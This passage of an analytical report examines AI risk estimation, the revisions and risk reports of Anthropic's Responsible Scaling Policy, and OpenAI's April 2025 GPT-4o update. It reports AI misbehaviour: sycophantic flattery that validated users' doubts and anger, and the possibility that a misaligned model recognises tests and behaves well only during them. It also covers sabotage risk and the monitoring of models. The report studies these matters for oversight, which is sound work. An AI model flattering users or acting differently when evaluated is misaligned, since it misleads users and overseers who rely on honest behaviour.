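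Another difficulty is the number of connections between the parts of a risk model. A model with *n* factors has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45. Most current risk models treat the factors as independent, which is doubtful for AI because an AI model that gets better at one part of an attack has probably got better at others. Factors can also be linked through people's choices. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will attempt them, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this effect. Estimating all 45 connections in a ten-factor model would mean asking the experts for 45 more numbers, which they may know even less about. Some participants therefore preferred simple models and warned that extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

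The benchmarks raised further doubts, because developers can tune a model to do well on them and because they stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. Participants wanted tests designed around particular scenarios, so that the experts would have less to guess.

Validating these models is harder still because the AI catastrophes that matter most have never happened, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. If a model predicts that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing a certain step, a controlled trial can check that prediction. Assessors can also vary each input to see which ones change the result, but neither check shows that the model's overall estimate is right.

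Participants also questioned the use of simulated experts. An AI that estimates the danger of AI may share blind spots with the systems it assesses, and a future model might have reasons to give a misleading answer. But participants did not want to rule the technique out, because few human specialists understand both AI and the relevant field.

They were more hopeful about using several models side by side, as climate scientists do. Two models' estimates of the yearly damage may differ by a factor of five, but if one safeguard works better than another in both models, that may be enough for a company choosing between the two safeguards.

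Some participants thought current estimates should count as lower bounds because any set of scenarios leaves out part of the risk. That is reasonable for the total risk, but the estimate for a single scenario could be too high or too low. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and face no improved defences, which raises its estimates for individual scenarios. It also handles rare, very large losses poorly, which lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is bigger.

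### Events that are not in the model

Better data and better-calibrated experts would improve the estimates for the nine scenarios but would not account for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues raise this objection to risk analysis for advanced AI in general.

The SaferAI team accept part of this. Murray and colleagues write that an entirely new kind of threat would need a different approach. Their calculation also works poorly for threats that people can imagine but have not yet seen. If no amateur has ever attacked a given type of industrial plant, the baseline number of attacks is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. The experts would have to invent an absolute number with nothing to compare it to. Murray and colleagues defend focusing on familiar attacks by arguing that new ones are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.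 That may well be true of ordinary losses in a normal year, but it is a weak argument about catastrophes, where one new event could outweigh everything else.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that two groups work together permanently. One writes detailed accounts of possible disasters, including what causes them and what might stop them. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. The writers use these estimates to revise their scenarios and add new ones, and decision-makers receive a summary. In each round, the underwriters try to estimate the likelihood and cost of some events that nobody had imagined before.

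Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to stay independent because people who have spent weeks on a frightening story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. The separation can also correct excessive fear. A vague worry that AI will "destroy the economy" is hard to argue with, but once somebody writes down how it would happen, an underwriter can examine each stage and may find one very unlikely.

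The Atlanta car-bomb exercise is only a partial precedent. The US government asked insurers how much they would lose in the attack, but not how likely it was. Insurers know the value of the buildings and the wages of the workers in the affected area, so they can estimate the damage with some confidence. Carpenter and colleagues also want underwriters to estimate the probability, for which there are no past claims to consult.

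The more exactly a scenario specifies the street, the bomb and the weather, the easier the damage is to calculate, but the less likely that exact event is to occur. The underwriters therefore have to decide what wider class of events each scenario represents, and two underwriters could choose very different classes. SaferAI's team had the same problem when they narrowed their scenarios to make them possible to estimate, and they ended up without a figure for the total risk from cyberattacks.

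The list of scenarios will also never be complete. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process cannot eliminate the deepest uncertainty. A hundred well-written scenarios are better than nine, but we still wouldn't know how many are missing.

### When a doubtful number helps

Murray and colleagues make a good case for estimating the risk even when the figures are this uncertain, rather than saying openly that it cannot be estimated. A prediction that AI will increase cybercrime tenfold can be proved wrong if recorded losses barely change, while a claim that the increase is "significant" can hardly be proved wrong. One of their ransomware models predicts that gangs will attack much more often once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see the difference. The test will be imperfect because AI and crime are changing at the same time, but a rating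 of "moderate" would be harder to test.

A company that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to decide whether to release the model, and either choice implies a view about how large the risk is.

On the other hand, people tend to drop the caveats when they repeat numbers, as happened in the executive summary of the 1975 reactor study. A company under pressure to release a model could also choose the method that gives the answer it wants. It would have plenty of room to do so, because estimates from human and simulated experts sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten.

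An uncertain estimate can be good enough for one decision but not for another. In the example of the forty attempts, suppose the experts can say only that the expected loss with AI is between $12.5 million and $48 million a year. A proposed safeguard would halve the chance of success at one of the four steps. Because the chances multiply, it would also halve the expected loss, saving between about $6 million and $24 million a year. If the safeguard costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying even at the low end of that range, and the company doesn't need a better estimate. If it costs $15 million a year, the answer depends on the true figure, so further research would be worth paying for.

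If the safeguard costs $30 million, it isn't worth buying according to the model. This conclusion is less secure than the first one, because the safeguard might also prevent a disaster missing from the model, and that could easily be worth more than the difference between the safeguard's cost and its estimated benefit. Missing events can only strengthen the case for a safeguard, so an incomplete estimate can justify taking a precaution but is poor grounds for doing without one.

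The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to release a model. To show that the risk is acceptable, a company needs an upper limit on it, and none of these methods can yet provide one for catastrophic harm. In that case, it is more honest for the company to explicitly decline to give a total, though it can still give estimates for the scenarios that somebody has studied. Declining is only useful if it changes the release, for example by delaying it or limiting it to fewer users. A company that still releases the model to everyone on the planned date is in practice treating the risk as zero.

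## Anthropic's scaling policy: from capability thresholds to risk reports

A company that can't estimate the total risk from its AI can still decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

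### If-then commitments

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stated set of safeguards in place or pause. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the standard for the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place that kept the risk acceptable.

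Capability thresholds still depended on probability estimates, although they seemed to avoid them. Two people might disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, yet agree that a model able to help with one should have strong filters. They would then only need to find out whether the model had that ability, which seemed like something a laboratory could test. But capability is only one part of risk. Somebody also had to decide how much help counted as dangerous and which safeguards made the risk acceptable, and both decisions depend on how many people would attempt an attack and how often a filter would stop them.

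Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about such models, and that governments would help with protections no company could provide alone. Anthropic had therefore promised to meet the higher standards before it knew what they would require.

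### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

The first threshold that mattered required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and to use it.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report released with the model in May 2025, describes a study of this question. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Graders gave the internet-only plans an average score of 25%. Plans written with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, and those written with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score.

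That ratio is hard to turn into an estimate of risk. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may be as useless as one that earns 25% if an attack needs every step to be right, but it may be close to working if a determined person could correct the remaining mistakes. The groups were also small, the participants were not terrorists, and nobody tried to carry out a plan.

Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

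The precaution was easy to justify despite the uncertainty because it was affordable. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost to its business. The safeguards required at the next levels would cost more.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic was calling this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

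A wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, should provide better evidence than a written test. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were still ambiguous, largely because stronger models become available before such long studies end. If a trial takes nine months from recruitment to final analysis and a company releases a better model every three months, the results apply to a model three generations old.

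Such a trial is still useful if it finds a danger. If the old model gave beginners substantial help, its successors probably can too, unless their developer has removed the ability. A reassuring result is much less useful, because the newer models may be able to give help that the old one couldn't. A company could avoid this problem by waiting for the trial before releasing anything, but it would fall nine months behind its rivals. If it doesn't wait, it can use the results to strengthen its safeguards but can hardly use them to justify a release.

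The ambiguity also undermined one of the original purposes of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing them clear evidence of a dangerous ability. It now admitted that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. A government reluctant to regulate is unlikely to change its mind because a company says it cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

### A shorter buffer and a longer interval

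Other parts of the measurement were also harder than the 2023 policy assumed. In its running log of changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay hardly mattered, and Anthropic said the delay had made the tests better. But the company also concluded that the short interval was leading its teams to test often but less thoroughly, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

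That was a reasonable tradeoff, though it allows a model to change more between full assessments. Some earlier tests had also left out simple ways to get a model's best performance that ordinary users can try, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously understated the models' abilities.

The original policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer. Testers were supposed to show that a model was far enough below a threshold that one trained with six times as much "effective compute" would be below it too. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. This requires a reliable forecast of how ability grows. If a model's score on a test rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute, a sixfold increase adds about 13 points,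 so a model that scores 40% would still be well below a threshold of 70%. But the forecast fails if the model suddenly learns a missing skill.

Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It relied on rough predictions and dropped the numerical buffer from the October 2024 version of the policy. The new version required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever makes the case.

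Judgement mattered even more for AI research. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the threshold.

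### Version 3.0 and its successors

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the tests had become ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards were very hard for one company to provide. For example, RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. It considers that level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

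Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest edition, in force since 8 July, keeps this arrangement for four kinds of danger:

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
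|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, covering well-funded attackers too |
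| Sabotage important work, using wide access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor them | A strong argument that the models will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, especially on AI | Security research, central logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review of risk reports | Strong arguments covering states, malicious staff (up to the chief executive) and the models themselves |

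The middle column lists what Anthropic expects to achieve alone. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the measures in the right-hand column unless others act too. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy treated security against theft by states as a future requirement, while the new one lists it only among the recommendations.

A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists more specific goals, which Anthropic calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that finds ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals are easier to check than a promise of adequate safety, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has met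 them.

The larger change was the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. For each danger, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover models on sale and some that only the company's own staff use. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

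At least one outside organisation must review the full report if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge the conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. In other cases, Anthropic decides whether to invite a review, unless the Trust asks for one.

### How the August 2026 report reached "low"

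Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement. The 186-page report was published on 14 August. Its section on misalignment (when an AI pursues goals its developer did not intend) focuses mainly on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called "Model 2".

Anthropic's argument about misalignment makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have covert abilities strong enough to do much damage unnoticed. The next three concern the models' inclinations. They are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that hidden misalignment limited to certain situations would also do little harm. The fifth and sixth are that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though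 Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that affects everything a model does. The last two are that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that the risk of someone deliberately training a model to be misaligned is low.

This resembles a reactor engineer's event tree, in that harm occurs only if the model has the ability and the inclination to cause it and the safeguards fail. But Anthropic expresses likelihood in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which different readers will take to mean different probabilities.

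The grades also depend on how well the pieces of evidence combine. Anthropic calls hidden, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four arguments, each of which it says supports "unlikely" at most. The arguments draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of those models' behaviour. Several moderate arguments can together justify a strong conclusion if they are independent.

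Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each of the four pieces of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is safe as if it is not. If they are independent, the odds fall to:

1 to (4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 1 to 324, or about 0.3%

If one flaw could make all four pieces of evidence look reassuring together, they count as only one piece. The odds then fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%, which is 25 times as high as if the four were independent. If a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, that could be such a flaw, at least for the evidence that comes from watching models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, along with sudden changes in ability as models grow.

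If the risk assessment has missed an important event, the claim that fails is that Anthropic has considered enough dangers. The assessment supports this claim in about two pages, compared with nine for the claim about covert abilities. Length is a crude measure, and even a much longer section could not prove completeness, but the verdict depends on this claim as much as on the better-documented ones. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning, but Claude is not an independent judge of whether Claude can be trusted.

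Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, but it did not slow development broadly. Reactor risk estimates are similarly revised after precursors to an accident, such as a stuck valve.

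The report also retroactively worsened Anthropic's February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, according to a blog post on its security findings, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A better biology test would not have found the fault, because it lay in the safeguard and not in the model. The February rating had relied heavily on a filter that nobody had checked everywhere. This is a good argument for assessments that follow the risk all the way to the user.

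Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises AI companies, was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose.

### What outside reviewers could check

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. A survey about use of the model had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

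METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. An assessment can reach the right answer for inadequate reasons, and people who read only the original report could not have known that this one had.

The terms of a review also matter. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the terms offered little protection, so readers' confidence in the review depends partly on how Anthropic used its veto.

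METR later received much wider access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster, but METR could share its main conclusions freely. This is much better than no review, but the public now has to trust the reviewers instead of the company.

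### A threshold that depends on a forecast

The same study is relevant to the fourth danger in the policy, AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI abilities advance by two years of normal progress in one year and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, two years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

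Anthropic has redefined this threshold several times in 2026. In the July version, it clarifies that the threshold is not met if progress holds steady or slows, even if AI makes that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

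Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two falls near the middle of that range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

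Four days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

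Using a forecast is sensible when a danger could develop faster than researchers can study it. But if-then commitments were originally appealing because test results would determine when to act, and here the decision depended on a forecast.

### Did the commitments weaken when they began to bind?

Critics say that Anthropic gave up its promises just as they became hard to keep. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke commitments that many people had relied on when making important decisions, most seriously the implied promise to pause if safeguards fell short.

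The timing of Anthropic's changes partly supports this charge. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it said it could barely rule out that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and the requirement to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels.

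Anthropic has an explanation for each change. It argued, for instance, that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, so a few employees capable of stealing the model made little difference. That argument is plausible, but the pattern of revisions matters more than any single one because a company that can revise its own rules can usually find a plausible reason to do so.

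Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by pointing to a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. In Williams and Freund's summary, he argues that the ASL-3 protections alone took great effort, that the highest security standards are not yet possible, and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. They also report a subtler argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

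The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The footnote makes the change smaller, but it does not help Anthropic's reputation for candour, because many people understood the promise as binding and the company did not correct them.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but later viewed it more favourably. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think it better to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. They value the risk reports and roadmap, and note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and that Anthropic still assesses itself. They also think it could have promised more on its own,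 such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before releasing a very capable model.

That last criticism is the hardest to answer. Competition is a good reason not to promise a level of security that no company can achieve, but it is a weak justification for dropping duties that one company can perform alone, such as making a full case that it has dealt with the risks of automated research.

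The November declaration supports both sides. If Karnofsky is right, a company will be more honest about crossing a threshold when the consequences of admitting it are milder, and Anthropic did declare the threshold met despite uncertain evidence. Critics can reply that this was easy to do because the declaration no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, or if all such competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Such clear evidence will rarely exist, because competitors keep their work secret.

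Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants legislation to fill some of the policy's gaps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The law would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, which would remove the company's main reason for not promising to pause.

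## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: released despite testers' doubts

Scaling policies deal with rare catastrophes, but AI companies also have to decide whether ordinary product updates are fit to release. OpenAI got this wrong in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

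OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Training that rewarded agreement

To refine a model, OpenAI has it write answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving fresher data and the chatbot's memory of its users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal, which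 had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal that favours agreement scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the second signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If engineers add two such signals with 20% each, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. A team that tested each addition separately would have seen the frank answer score higher both times.

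OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up within seconds and discover the mistake only after losing money on the plan.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

The company had four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
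| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users | Thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too prone to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy.

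OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion in the channel never became a formal objection. In that case, the testers had identified the fault quite precisely, but OpenAI's process had no way for their finding to affect the release decision.

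OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. A company that held back a release over every vague doubt would delay many good updates, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers' doubts turn out to be mistaken. But OpenAI could have waited a week or two and written a test for what was bothering the testers. The delay would have done little harm, because the update was a modest improvement to a product that already worked.

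### A full scorecard without the right test

The update's sycophancy was easy to foresee. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Yet no test in the release process measured it, so the update could do well on every test and still be sycophantic.

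Such a list can be very long. The safety tests in OpenAI's system card for o3, a different model released the same month, cover harmful requests, attempts to get past safeguards, invented facts, guesses about people in photographs, social bias and conflicting instructions. Outside organisations also tested o3 for hacking, deception and the ability to work alone. None of these tests measures sycophancy, and adding more questions to them would not have changed that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from its pre-release risk framework days before the GPT-4o update. A test for it might well have missed everyday flattery, though.

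The A/B test was misleading because it counted the model's flattery as a success. OpenAI had used thumbs-up clicks both to train the model and to help judge it. If training had taught the model to win clicks by flattery, the same flattery would have raised its score in the test. A larger test would have had the same bias and only made the company more confident in the result.

How often people returned was also a doubtful measure. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, but the result is still a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

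### Does release teach what testing can't?

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use them. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." In an earlier post on misuse of its language models, OpenAI reported that the misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

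The April update partly supports this argument. Users complained right away. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Within two days of the full release, public use had revealed what OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI could also undo the mistake quickly, because it controls the computers ChatGPT runs on and still had the earlier version.

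But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the fault probably reached hundreds of millions of them. If OpenAI had first released the update to 1% of its users, about 5 million people would have tried it, and some would surely have complained about the fault. In 2023 the company had said that it released new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people", much as Waymo does with its cars, but this update went from a small trial to everyone in two days.

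OpenAI did try the update on a small group first, in the A/B test, and those users liked it. But the test collected clicks and usage figures, which are a poor way to detect that a chatbot has started flattering its users. A small release only helps if the developer looks for problems as well as measuring what people prefer.

The reversal was also less complete than it seemed. OpenAI went back to a version from late March to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version. People notice a sudden change in a chatbot more easily than a gradual one, so complaints are more likely to reveal a problem with the latest update than one that has built up over several.

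Some harms take much longer to appear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much the April update contributed, since it lasted only days, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But the cases do reveal a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress, so nobody was collecting the evidence in the company's own records.

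Even a company that looks for such harm may miss it in a small trial. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version raised that rate by a fifth, to 0.084%. With 100,000 people using each version, the company would expect 70 cases with the old one and 84 with the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 70,000 more cases.

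Iterative deployment fails completely if the developer can't reverse the release, as when it publishes a model's weights, or if the first serious failure is already a catastrophe. OpenAI accepts much of this. It says some future risks may be unacceptable relative to the benefits, and that it may then test models in secure settings or restrict them to trusted users. It also says anyone planning to share weights should consider how a malicious person could modify the model. The argument for iterative deployment is therefore strongest for faults that appear quickly, do limited damage and are easy to reverse. The sudden flattery of late April fits that description fairly well, but a delusion that develops gradually in a user does not.

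### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* notes, from the same report, that some dangerous abilities of GPT-4 were discovered only two months into testing. Testers with a week would have missed them unless their methods had become much faster.

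The sources also complained about which versions of its models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, by first training the model further on relevant material to bring out its abilities. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. Some other tests used checkpoints, which are versions saved before training ends. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

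The usual contrast between six months for GPT-4 and a few days for later models is somewhat unfair. OpenAI spent those six months making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it, whereas the later figures describe how long particular evaluators had. Still, the companies' own system cards confirm that outside evaluators often get little time. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them:

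| Model | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of these evaluations lasted that long, though the list may not be typical because many system cards give no figure. Developers also run their own tests, but a short window limits what outsiders can attempt. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

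Extra time before the GPT-4o update would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build a test for the fault. The existing automated tests would have missed the fault however long they ran, and the testers who noticed it had already done so before release.

### How much was commercial pressure?

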